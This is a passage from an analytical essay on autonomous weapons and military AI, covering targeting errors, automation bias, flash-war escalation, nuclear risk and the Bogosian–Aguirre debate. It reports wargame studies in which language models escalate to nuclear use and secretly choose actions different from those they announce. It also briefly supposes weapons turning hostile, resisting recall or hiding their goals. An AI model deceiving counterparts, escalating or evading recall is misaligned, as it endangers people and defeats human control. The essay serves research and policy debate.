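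Maven's image-recognition software identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and less than 30 percent of the time in conditions such as bad weather. These Pentagon figures, repeated in Air Force Times, are from 2024, and the software has probably improved since. They cover all kinds of objects, so they do not measure how often Maven mistook civilians for soldiers.

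An enemy can deliberately make misidentification worse. Crootof's *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026) describes a DARPA test in which eight Marines tried to approach a system trained to detect Marines. Some somersaulted, some hid under a cardboard box and one pretended to be a fir tree. The system, which had learned what Marines look like when they walk normally, detected none of them. Simple camouflage works in Ukraine too. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that the head of a Ukrainian drone company said automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets there.

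Hiding from a weapon mostly protects soldiers, but false targets can get other people killed. Accidental interference created a phantom missile in 2003, and an enemy who could produce the same signal deliberately might trick a battery into shooting at friendly aircraft.

### When a person's approval adds nothing

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine proposes, even when other evidence contradicts it. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. Crootof writes that the ship's combat system had marked the airliner with the symbol for a fighter jet and that the crew believed it, even though a fighter is about half the airliner's size. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military accidents, puts much of the blame on how such software is built and bought.

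Automation bias may also lead people to stop checking because the machine has raised no alarm, which is apparently what happened before the Minab strike. Training reduces the problem but does not remove it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that even pilots are prone to this bias when their displays are badly designed.

A human reviewer can improve a machine's decisions only by having information the machine lacks or by noticing something it missed, and both take time. Suppose software proposes 100 targets and 10 of them are wrong. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each, comparing old and new images, might reject eight of the wrong ones, leaving two wrongful attacks. A reviewer with five seconds sees little more than the software's label. If that reviewer rejects one proposal in 20, roughly at random, an average of between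 nine and ten wrongful attacks go ahead. The weapon is nominally semi-autonomous in both cases, but with the hurried reviewer it behaves almost exactly like an autonomous one.

The Defense Science Board found that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield, with weak links to other radars and headquarters, so its operators had little information to check their own screen against. Hawley concluded that a poorly trained crew turns an automated weapon into a "de facto fully automated system". The Pentagon has long required "positive human control" of such weapons, but he saw people treat the rule as satisfied if someone was sitting at the console. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* judged that automation and its speed were probably enough by themselves to cause the loss of the Tornado, though other systems might have prevented it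 if they had worked.

In Iran, there were more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, but people could have checked a fixed target such as the naval base weeks or years earlier. At ten minutes per target, reviewing 1,000 would take about 167 hours of work. Crootof notes that the Pentagon had previously hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm. A group that size with the right skills could have finished the review in about an hour, but the government had since eliminated those positions. The lack of scrutiny was therefore largely a choice about staff and priorities, which supports Crootof's view that the decision process deserves more blame than the AI.

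An accurate machine can also lead people to attack civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that during the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, an early version of Maven spotted a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. Two men died and a third lost an arm. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home, a claim the US military rejected. The software detected the vehicle correctly, but people had to work out who was inside.

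### Could such weapons spare civilians?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks that autonomous weapons could eventually kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire until a target is confirmed, while a frightened soldier may shoot first. It would not act out of anger or to avenge dead friends. It could also combine information from more sensors than a person can follow, and report crimes that soldiers might hide. But Arkin told Communications of the ACM that weapons that cannot do as well as human fighters should not go into service, and he supported a moratorium until people understood them better.

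The best evidence for Arkin's view is how badly people perform in war. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, about one in ten admitted to mistreating civilians, such as by hitting them or needlessly damaging their property. Arkin also cites the Vincennes, but his lesson is almost the opposite of Crootof's. In his reading, the crew expected an attack and ignored information that did not fit, a mistake that a machine without expectations might avoid. Both readings are reasonable, because the crew trusted the symbol on the screen and disregarded other data from the same system.

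Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of the incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan. Software that halved those errors would have prevented about a quarter of the incidents, while software that doubled them would have raised the total by half. In the 2024 figures, Maven made two and a half times as many errors as the analysts did. The case for such weapons depends on whether the next generation makes fewer errors than people do or more, and Arkin's argument does not settle that.

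Shabibi found no evidence that Maven had reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where the US military introduced it in December 2017. Recorded harm rose, but this is weak evidence that Maven caused the rise, because the US had loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia earlier that year, and which strikes used the software is still secret. A proper comparison would need similar missions with and without Maven, under the same rules.

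The drones in Kokhanovskyy's Ukrainian trial could have held their fire, as Arkin hoped robots would, because they had no lives to protect. Kokhanovskyy instead described them as killing everything they saw in the area. Whether a machine holds its fire depends on the orders and software its owners give it. Reliability is also still a problem. Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic sells AI to armed forces, as saying this year that frontier models were "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons.

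Arkin is right that people set a low standard, and an autonomous weapon might well beat it at a narrow task such as telling a radar from a bus. But no public evidence yet shows such a weapon sparing civilians whom soldiers would have killed.

### Did any weapon pursue a goal of its own?

No known case involved a weapon pursuing its own goal. The Patriots were operating as designed, to stop missiles, but on false information about what was in the sky. The drones in Zaporizhzhia were heading for a target that people had chosen. If Kokhanovskyy's account is true, his drones killed the kind of people he sent them to kill. Maven produced lists for its users. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites former officials who said that the AI systems in Iran had largely worked as programmed, while the people around them struggled to keep up.

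This is only limited reassurance about future weapons, which may run far more capable software than today's drones. It could also be hard to tell from the outside whether a drone had learned a wrong goal or misidentified its target, because the damage would look the same.

Investigators could tell these apart from a record of what the software detected and how it scored its options. But drones that cut their radio link and explode on impact usually leave no such record. Small Wars Journal describes the same problem with war crimes, where it is hard to establish what happened or who was responsible without logs or video.

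## How automated forces could start or widen a war without hostile goals

The weapons in these incidents harmed only people near their targets. Automated forces could do far more damage if they helped start a war or turned a small clash into a large one. They could do this while working as designed, without surpassing their designers, acquiring a hostile goal or resisting recall.

### The stock-market crash of May 2010

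Paul Scharre calls one version of this danger a "flash war", after the "flash crash" on American markets on 6 May 2010. In *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the CFTC and SEC, which regulate futures and share trading, traced the crash to a fund that was selling 75,000 futures contracts to protect itself against falling share prices. The fund left the sale to a program that each minute sold 9 percent of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the minute before, whatever the price, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. Posner noted in *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash* that a sale of that size, $4.1 billion, would usually take about five hours, but this one took 20 minutes.

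The other side of the loop was a group of high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. The Economist's *What caused the flash crash* (2010) describes how the two reacted to each other:

1. The traders' computers bought many of the fund's contracts, planning to sell them on.
2. About ten minutes later they held more than they wanted and began to sell heavily.
3. Few other buyers appeared, so the computers sold the same contracts back and forth to one another. This raised the number of trades without adding real demand.
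4. The fund's program responded to the extra trades by selling faster.

The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, or 2,700 a minute, which implies that the market was trading about 30,000 a minute. If the fast traders doubled that volume by trading contracts with each other, the program would sell 5,400 a minute even though there were no more real buyers than before.

The contracts lost more than 5 percent of their value in four and a half minutes, according to extracts from the official report in Mother Jones (2010). An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused trading in them for five seconds, and their price began to recover. The Dow Jones index of leading shares fell by as much as 9.1 percent that day. Some people in the industry doubted the regulators' explanation, according to Euromoney's *Securities trading*, so the crash is better used to illustrate such a loop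 than to prove how one starts.

### How a flash war could begin

Suppose two countries patrol a disputed border with drones. Each has set its software to keep 10 percent more drones in the air than the other side, and to open fire if it detects more than 500 enemy drones. Both begin with 100. One side goes up to 110, so the other launches enough to reach 121, and the first responds with 133. After 17 increases, one side has more than 500 drones and the other opens fire. If each increase takes ten seconds, this happens in less than three minutes. Both programs have followed their instructions, and neither government wanted a battle.

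If one side's rule is to keep *a* times as many drones as its opponent, and the opponent's rule is to keep *b* times as many as the first side, each full exchange multiplies the numbers by *a* × *b*. They grow if the product is greater than 1. A country with *a* = 1.1 avoids this growth against an opponent with *b* = 0.8, because the product is 0.88, but not against one with *b* = 1. Its engineers can't tell whether the numbers will grow by testing their own software, because the enemy keeps *b* secret.

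Stock exchanges can stop such a loop because all the traders use the same exchange. In an article republished by his think tank, CNAS (2018), Scharre pointed out that battlefields have no equivalent of the circuit breakers that suspend trading in a share. A country could build a pause into its own weapons, but it would risk being attacked while they waited. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, summarised his view that armed forces might take people out of decisions without necessarily wanting to, because each side has to keep up with an enemy that reacts faster.

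No flash war is known to have happened, and the comparison with markets has limits. Drones take minutes or hours to reach a target, so people would often have more time to step in than stock traders did. The fastest loops would probably involve jamming, cyberattacks and missile defence. After a battle between drones, both governments could also accept the loss of some machines and stop before it became a war. The danger is much greater if automated weapons do something in the first few minutes that is hard to ignore, such as sinking a ship with hundreds of sailors aboard.

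### Wars that cost the attacker fewer lives

Autonomous weapons could also make governments more willing to start wars deliberately. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, argue that losing soldiers makes it politically harder to attack another country, and that machines reduce those losses. Their argument holds without superhuman AI, and even if the weapons are good at telling soldiers from civilians. They assume, optimistically by their own account, that the machines kill no more civilians than a conventional army would. Better weapons increase the risk of war because they can replace more soldiers.

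Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect autonomous weapons to cause more small clashes between countries of similar strength, any of which might grow into a larger war. They expect a strong country that attacks a weak one to face less opposition at home. The weaker side can no longer deter the invasion by killing soldiers, so it may turn to terrorism, assassination and attacks on the invader's civilians. They also warn that with fewer people on the battlefield, journalists and politicians would find it harder to learn about war crimes.

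Fewer deaths in each war can still mean more deaths overall if wars become more common. Suppose an invasion with soldiers kills 10,000 attackers and 30,000 people in the invaded country. If machines replaced the soldiers and no attackers died, the total would fall from 40,000 to 30,000. If such invasions then became a third more common, as many people would die as before, but all of them would be on the invaded side.

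Scharre told 80,000 Hours that people will probably still have to suffer and die before wars can end politically. If he is right, machines could make a war easier to start but no easier to end. Two governments might destroy each other's drones for months before one had to attack people to end the war.

The argument that replacing soldiers with machines would lead to more wars is weakest on how much soldiers' deaths restrain governments now. Russia, for example, has kept fighting in Ukraine despite very heavy losses. Replacing soldiers might therefore change how democracies behave more than how autocracies do, because voters in a democracy can punish a government for casualties. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give reasons to expect more wars but don't estimate how many more.

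### Six ways AI could raise the risk of nuclear war

The worst outcome of a war that starts or spreads this way would be a nuclear exchange. Maas and colleagues identify six ways AI could make one more likely, most of which don't involve giving a machine control of nuclear weapons.

| Where AI comes in | How it could raise the risk |
|---|---|
| Launch decisions | Software with authority to launch, or to choose targets after an order, acts on a false alarm |
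| Time pressure | Faster warfare gives leaders less time to think, and so does the mere belief that the enemy's AI is fast |
| Supporting systems | A fault spreads to nuclear forces from AI used in, for example, a power grid or an intelligence database |
| Information | Fabricated or distorted reports mislead leaders about what is happening |
| Cyberattacks | AI helps someone break into nuclear command systems, or an attack on ordinary forces looks like an attempt to do so |
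| Balance of forces | AI finds hidden nuclear weapons, so a first strike looks more likely to succeed |

Only some of these would lead to a deliberate nuclear attack. Leaders might also act on false information, or an accident might cause a launch that nobody had properly decided on. A third country could provoke a war between two others by interfering with their warning systems.

AI could make a deliberate attack more tempting by making nuclear submarines easier to find. A country keeps nuclear missiles at sea so that some will survive a surprise attack and deter it. Suppose it has four submarines on patrol, and an enemy has a 50 percent chance of finding each one. If the chances are independent, the enemy has only about a 6 percent chance of finding all four. If cheap underwater drones raise the chance for each submarine to 95 percent, the chance of finding all four rises to about 81 percent.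 The country may then fear losing its missiles and feel pressure to fire them early in a crisis. Maas and colleagues note that drones sent only to watch nuclear forces could cause the same fear, because they might look like preparation for an attack.

Direct AI control of nuclear weapons currently seems the least likely route to war. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that could be switched on in a crisis. If it then detected an attack and lost contact with the Kremlin, it could launch Soviet missiles semi-automatically, with a few people still involved. Seven of the nine nuclear powers have now said in some form that people will control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

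Human control helps only if the person has time to question what the system reports. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. Scharre asks whether an AI would have reached the same conclusion. A human officer with much less time, or more trust in the software, might not have either.

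Maas and colleagues rank these dangers above drone swarms because the means of destruction already exist. They cite an American war plan from 1962 that would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the target countries alone. They also cite research suggesting that 100 nuclear bombs dropped on cities could produce enough smoke to cripple world agriculture, though some scientists dispute such models. A swarm attack on that scale would require producing an enormous number of drones, whereas AI would only have to contribute to one wrong decision about weapons that are ready to fire. Drone production has grown since they wrote, which weakens their doubts about swarms but does not affect this reasoning.

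Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, written for philanthropists, reaches a similar conclusion. According to the report, speed, complexity and excessive trust in machines could make war between great powers more likely, and these risks are neglected compared with humanitarian concerns. Neither analysis shows how much AI has changed the probability of nuclear war. AI might also reduce some risks, for example by recognising a false alarm that a tired officer would have believed.

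### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tried to learn how AI might behave in such a crisis by putting language models in charge of imaginary countries. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known early experiment. In each run, eight copies of one model each led a country for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. The experiment tested five models, running each ten times in each of three scenarios.

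All five models became more aggressive early in the games, even when no conflict had started. The increases were often sudden and hard to predict. GPT-3.5 used nuclear weapons in about 0.2 percent of its actions in the peaceful scenario, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used them in any scenario. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training in safety and following instructions used them in about 7 percent of its actions. One explanation it generated was "We have it! Let's use it." These models are long obsolete, but the gap between the two versions of GPT-4 suggests that this training made a large difference.

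Newer models performed no better in a more demanding test. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers through 21 games, 329 turns in all. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intended action and secretly chose an actual one, which could differ from the one announced. Sometimes a built-in accident replaced the chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the model whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

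At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for a battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. In 76 percent, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, the kind aimed at the enemy's homeland. Full strategic war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and twice GPT-5.2 chose an action just below that level, which the accident rule then raised to full strategic war. No model made a concession or surrendered, although eight of the available options allowed it. After one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other reduced its aggression only 25 percent of the time.

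Deadlines seemed to matter greatly. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all its games with one. A known deadline removed the chance to recover later from a losing position. Payne could not fully separate the effects of the deadlines and the scenarios, because each deadline was tied to a particular scenario. Still, the same model looked restrained in one kind of test and became dangerous in another, though its goal in both was to win for its country.

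Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much less nuclear use. They asked eight models to recommend actions in 151 written scenarios on nuclear policy, about half of them crises, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crises, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time, though they recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent of answers. The advice was also inconsistent. When asked the same crisis question five times, with the options in random order, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 percent of cases.

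*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) made nuclear attack as attractive as possible by giving nine models the last move of a game in which a launch guaranteed victory and the enemy could not retaliate. GPT-5.2's results varied widely across this experiment and the two others from 2026.

| Experiment | What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
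| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five actions in a written crisis | Less than 2% of answers |
| Payne | Lead a country against another model over many turns | 64% of games, counting tactical weapons |
| Touchent | Advise on the last move of a game that a launch would win | 93–100% of runs, depending on language and scenario |

The percentages measure different things, since a long game offers many chances to use a weapon and a single question offers only one. But they show that no single number can describe how likely GPT-5.2 is to use one. Language can matter too. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of Touchent's English runs and in none of the Japanese ones.

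A simulated crisis can reveal that a model lacks a firm rule against using nuclear weapons, or that a deadline can change its behaviour. Developers can then test whether a change in training fixes the problem. But a simulation can't show how likely the same model is to cause a real nuclear war. The models had nobody to protect, and Payne's scenarios pushed them to act, for instance by presenting a leader with an opportunity that might not come again. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues put people through the same scenarios, so their results don't show whether the models were more aggressive than human leaders would have been.

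Real armed forces would also be more likely to use a model as an adviser than as a commander. The most realistic experiment would give officers the same crisis with and without a model's advice, and measure how often the advice changed their decisions. A model that recommended a nuclear threat in one answer out of five might have little influence on experienced staff, or might gradually make such threats seem normal.

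### Soldiers saved and wars started

Anthony Aguirre has compared the lives that autonomous weapons might save with those they might cost. Suppose a war fought by people would kill *N* soldiers and has a probability *p* of leading to a much larger war that would kill *M* people. The expected number of deaths is *N* + *pM*. If machines replace all the soldiers but raise the probability of the larger war to *q*, the expected number becomes *qM*, a change of (*q* − *p*)*M* − *N*. Aguirre's formula for this change contains a slip, but correcting it does not affect his conclusion.

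If machines save 50,000 soldiers and the larger war would kill one billion people, the gain disappears once the probability of that war rises by 0.005 percentage points (50,000 divided by one billion), for example from 1 percent to 1.005 percent. A rise to 1.1 percent would add a net 950,000 expected deaths. The threshold is much higher if the larger war would kill only one million people, because its probability would then have to rise by five percentage points to cancel the same gain.

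This is a strong reason not to judge autonomous weapons only by the soldiers they save, but nobody can measure a change of 1 in 20,000. The estimates that Aguirre cites for the chance of nuclear war between great powers over the next few decades range from about 0.5 to 20 percent, a range nearly 4,000 times as wide as that change. By the same formula, if machines instead made the larger war less likely by 1 in 20,000, they would save another 50,000 lives on average.

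An incident from June 2019 suggests that both effects are possible. Iran shot down an American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz, and one of its commanders said that his forces had spared a crewed American aircraft nearby. President Trump then called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the expected 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone. The lack of a crew seems to have made it easier for Iran to fire and for the United States to refrain from retaliating.

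## How the long-term danger compares with the near-term ones

Autonomous weapons could attack the wrong target, carry out a massacre that people ordered, or speed up a conflict until leaders lost control of it. They could also come under hostile control if their own software turned hostile or if an AI or a small group took command of them. These four dangers differ widely in how much evidence supports them and how many people they could kill.

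| Danger | Evidence so far | Assumptions needed | Possible scale | Warning time | Who could prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battlefield error | Strong, with documented deaths | Armies go on using the weapons as they do now | A few to a few hundred deaths per incident | About a minute for a missile crew, weeks or years for a fixed target | Commanders, testers and the staff who check targets |
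| Mass attack ordered by people | No known autonomous case, but armies already buy small drones by the million | Someone wants a massacre, has enough drones that need no pilot, and gets them close to poorly defended people | Thousands of deaths, perhaps a million or more | Months while a stockpile grows, then minutes | Governments that control stockpiles and sales, and officers who refuse the order |
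| Fast escalation | No known flash war, but a similar loop in financial markets and nuclear use by AI models in simulated crises | Automated forces face each other and act before leaders can stop them | From a few lost drones to a nuclear war that kills hundreds of millions | Minutes to hours | Rival governments, mostly by acting together |
| Hostile weapons or seized forces | Laboratory results on bad goals, and coups by people without robots | For a hostile weapon, all five claims; for a seizure, someone gains command of a large automated force | From a nearly bloodless coup to human extinction | Possibly years, or none if an AI hides its goal | AI developers and armed forces, mostly before they hand over control |

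The evidence is strongest for battlefield error, whose worst case is the least severe. Paul Scharre told 80,000 Hours that many wars have begun with a miscalculation, but none clearly by accident. He also said escalation would leave some time to react, because missiles might take 20 minutes to arrive, a full exchange between two sides might take ten hours, and a ground invasion would still take days. Only cyberattacks could be over in minutes.

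Scharre thought a takeover by an AI or a small group would require armed forces far more automated than today's. He estimated that the US military was five to ten years behind the leading AI companies in adopting their technology. If that is right, people would have years to notice the danger growing. But American planners were already using Anthropic's Claude to rank targets in Iran in early 2026, so the delay can be much shorter for software at a headquarters than for weapons.

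### Multiplying the five claims

The long-term danger depends on five claims all being true: the weapon becomes capable enough, it turns hostile, attempts to recall it fail, it has enough force to do serious harm, and no rescue comes. The following percentages are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. If each claim has a 50 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 3 percent, and at 20 percent each it falls to about 0.03 percent. Someone moderately more sceptical about every claim would therefore estimate the risk to be almost a hundred times smaller.

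Each percentage should assume that the earlier claims are true, but people more often judge each claim separately, which can make the result much too low. Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and each of the five claims has a 90 percent chance of being true if it is hard and a 10 percent chance if it is easy. Judged separately, each claim has a 50 percent chance, and multiplying the five gives about 3 percent. But the chance that all five are true is the average of 59 percent and almost zero, which is about 30 percent, or roughly ten times as high.

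One argument against the long-term danger is that people would have many chances to stop a dangerous AI. They could decline to build it, keep it away from weapons of mass destruction, avoid automating the whole economy, or switch it off. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reply in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that most of these safeguards come after the AI exists. An AI that could out-plan and out-persuade people might get past all of them by the same means, so four safeguards might protect little better than one. Their reply assumes superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than people at nearly everything. A weapon that surpassed its designers only at air combat could not persuade people to let it past these safeguards.

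Multiplication can also make the risk look too high. A weapon that turned hostile while it was still clumsy might attack its own side during a trial, and its army would then be unlikely to buy thousands more. If that cut the chance of the hostile weapons having enough force from 50 to 10 percent, the total would fall from 3 percent to about 0.6 percent. The total also depends on how the scenario is divided. Ten claims at 50 percent each give only about 0.1 percent, even if the extra five just restate parts of the original ones. People could also seize a robotic force without any machine turning hostile. The five claims leave out that risk, so it has to be added separately.

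Multiplying the probability by the number of deaths widens the range further. A 0.03 percent chance of killing one million people gives about 320 expected deaths, roughly twice the toll of the school strike in Minab. A 3 percent chance of killing eight billion gives about 250 million. The long-term danger can therefore look similar to a single battlefield error or vastly worse, depending on the probability and death toll assumed, and nobody knows either figure.

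### Does either danger distract from the other?

Since no one can determine from the numbers which danger matters more, much of the dispute is about which one deserves attention. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told El País in 2024 that dramatic talk of existential threats "takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". A 2023 editorial in Nature said that such talk also encourages countries to race to develop AI, including AI for weapons. Applied to the military, the complaint is that people worry about rebellious machines when they should worry about problems such as out-of-date target databases.

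Swoboda and colleagues broke this argument into steps and tested each one. According to the argument, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy, helps companies steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for future AI. These effects then draw attention away from present harm. The researchers found little support for this. Funding for generative AI had grown almost eightfold since 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the worry about existential risk. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what one would expect if the argument were right. The researchers accepted that some trade-offs exist, but not that attention to one danger generally comes at the expense of the other.

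Most of this evidence concerns civilian problems such as bias and fake images, so it reveals little about attention to weapons. One of the paper's authors also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. But the institute's record is evidence against the distraction argument, because it organised the 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons, which was about the near-term dangers of arms races and misuse by people.

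Some people who worry about superintelligence object that campaigns about drones take up effort better spent elsewhere. Anthony Aguirre wrote a long defence of such campaigns because he had found that parts of the effective altruism movement doubted the issue mattered much. The movement tries to direct money and work to where they do the most good. Scharre, who spent years on autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours that they are "not really the scary stuff". He was more afraid that AI would help someone make a biological weapon.

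### The "Slaughterbots" film

The best-known campaign about drones centred on *Slaughterbots*, a short film released in November 2017. In it, armed forces build tiny drones that fly up to a person's head and set off an explosive charge. Terrorists get hold of them and carry out mass killings around the world. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Crowder (2017) that he wrote a one-page outline, a production company turned it into a script, and the Future of Life Institute paid for the film.

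Scharre called the film "very much science fiction" in an article summarised by his think tank, CNAS (2017). He agreed that the technology existed. What he disputed, according to Mind Matters (2018), were four assumptions in the plot:

- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- No effective defence against them exists.
- Governments can't keep military weapons away from terrorists.
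- Terrorists can organise large, coordinated attacks.

In a published reply quoted in *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), the film's makers argued that a few people could launch almost unlimited numbers of autonomous weapons because the weapons need no individual supervision. They pointed out that the Switchblade, a small drone for attacking people, was already in mass production. Russell, Tegmark and Walsh likewise warned in *Why We Really Should Ban Autonomous Weapons* that cheap micro-robots could let someone kill thousands of people anonymously.

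Scharre later said in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre* (2020), that he and Russell agreed about what the technology could do but disagreed about how people would respond with countermeasures and controls. He has since made much the same point about scale as the film's makers, telling 80,000 Hours that 10,000 remotely controlled drones need 10,000 operators, whereas one person could launch a swarm of 100 autonomous ones.

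Events since 2017 have partly supported each side. Ukraine and Russia now make millions of small lethal drones, but they make them to fight soldiers, and defences have improved mainly around military bases. A comment on the forum post *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology* suggests that terrorists might find it simpler to drive into a crowd than to acquire a drone swarm, and that such weapons could be more useful to states as a deterrent.

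Kyle Bogosian, another writer in the effective altruism movement, described practical limits on drone attacks in a discussion of Aguirre's post, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*. He wrote that drones released from a shipping container and flying at 20 kilometres an hour would take half an hour to reach people ten kilometres away. By then word would have spread by phone, and most people would be indoors or in vehicles. Aguirre replied that this was speculative, and that having to protect every public place would itself be a heavy burden. Bogosian also wrote that a $100 micro-drone could fly only about 100 metres. But larger drones in Ukraine already strike up to 20 kilometres from the front, so limited range protects people less than he thought.

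The drones in the film obey people who order a mass attack, although viewers might easily take the film for a story about hostile machines. Scharre made a similar distinction in an interview with the Council on Foreign Relations. He ruled out robots building and launching other robots any time soon, and said the real issue was where in the process people would still be involved.

### Bogosian's defence of AI weapons

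Bogosian thinks autonomous weapons are more likely to do good than harm, and that campaigning against them is not worth the effort. He argues that if half of those who die in wars are civilians, replacing every soldier with a machine would halve the deaths in each war. Wars would then have to become more than twice as common before total deaths rose. If three-quarters of the dead are civilians, an increase of more than a third would be enough. He considers both increases unlikely, and notes that nobody condemns body armour for making war safer for soldiers. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect machines to make wars more common, but give no estimate that would show whether the increase would be large enough to raise total deaths.

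He also expects autonomous weapons to make fewer mistakes than critics fear. He argues that an army would not adopt a machine that shot its own troops, and that a machine that could recognise friendly uniforms could also tell enemy uniforms from civilian clothes. But the US Army adopted the Patriot, which shot down two friendly aircraft, and many fighters wear no uniform. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that AI might become better than people at seeing whether a man in a dark alley holds a rifle or a rake. But in some places civilians carry rifles to protect themselves from bandits, so correctly identifying a rifle would not show whether the man is an enemy.

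Bogosian's calculation about the Phalanx gun is less convincing. He counts two people killed in accidents with it. Replacing nine automatic guns on four American ships with 18 manned ones would have put 36 more sailors aboard. Because 71 of the roughly 1,000 crew on those ships died in attacks and collisions, he estimates that two or three of the extra sailors would have died. But he chose only ships that had suffered deadly incidents, and including the many Phalanx-equipped ships that never had one would lower the death rate and probably reverse his result.

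He argues that campaigns mostly influence Western democracies. Google, for instance, left the Pentagon's Project Maven after its employees protested. If China and Russia feel no such pressure, a campaign without a treaty could weaken the countries he thinks should be strong. Aguirre answered that governments can hardly negotiate a ban on something until they are willing to call it wrong.

Aguirre and Bogosian came closest to agreement on nuclear war. Aguirre had estimated that if autonomous weapons raised the chance of such a war by a tenth of its current value, the expected deaths would be between 500,000 and 150 million. Bogosian objected that the low end of this range came from multiplying the lowest estimates together, and the high end from multiplying the highest. Using middle values, four billion deaths and a 10 percent chance of war, he got 40 million. He compared this with the 650,000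 lives that automation would save over three decades if it cut deaths in wars between or within states by a quarter. He thought Aguirre's assumed increase was too pessimistic, but accepted that the nuclear risk mattered much more than some of the direct effects. On his own figures, a rise in the chance of nuclear war from 10 percent to 10.02 percent would cancel out the lives saved.

Bogosian defends AI weapons, but his main worry is who would control them in a domestic struggle for power, a danger he thinks deserves more attention than accidents. He points out that soldiers who broke with their governments helped the revolutions in Sudan and Armenia in 2018, and that machines might not do the same. He would support a rule that autonomous weapons must refuse to attack their own country's people.

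### Practice for governing advanced AI

Aguirre also argues that governing autonomous weapons is practice for governing much more powerful AI, which would be a reason to work on them even if the weapons themselves did limited harm. In both cases, each country fears falling behind and so has a reason to neglect safety. Both also require agreements that include armed forces, whereas bodies that set rules for civilian AI, such as the OECD, tend to leave out military uses. Aguirre thought autonomous weapons offered the easiest first success because the public disliked them and no strong lobby supported them.

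Scharre gave this argument qualified support in his interview with the Future of Life Institute. He said the stakes of autonomous weapons were "certainly not existential", and that the exact rules might not matter much. But he said reaching any agreement would build "institutional muscle memory", because the same people and organisations often work together again. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, for example, grew out of earlier campaigns against landmines and cluster bombs.

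Bogosian doubted that weapons were an easy place to start, because he expected defence companies to support them and armies to resist limits more strongly as the weapons became more useful. He thought civilian AI would be easier to agree on. Aguirre replied that few people cared enough about the civilian subjects Bogosian had listed, such as internet connectivity, to push for a treaty. The war in Ukraine has since strengthened Bogosian's argument, because drones have become essential to both armies.

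One reader of Aguirre's post saw at least a 30 percent chance that the first very powerful AI would come out of work on science, engineering or commercial services, and did not find it obvious that treaties about warfare were the right tool in that case. Aguirre accepted that his argument would then matter less. The strongest AI models now come from companies with mainly civilian customers, but armed forces use some of the same models, so any serious limits on them would still have to involve the military as well as companies. Practice with treaties also carries a risk, since one that failed publicly could persuade governments that limits on AI don't work.

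### From incompetent weapons to competent ones

If the near-term and long-term dangers were stages of one problem, solving the earlier stage would help with the later one. Scharre divides worries about autonomous weapons into those about weapons that fail and those about weapons that work. This suggests a single progression, in which early weapons are dangerous because they are incompetent and later ones because they are competent. Russell's concerns moved roughly this way. Russell (2022) recalls that Human Rights Watch wrote to him in 2013, asking him to support a ban and warning that robots might mistake children with toy guns for fighters. He later warned about weapons that could kill thousands of people efficiently.

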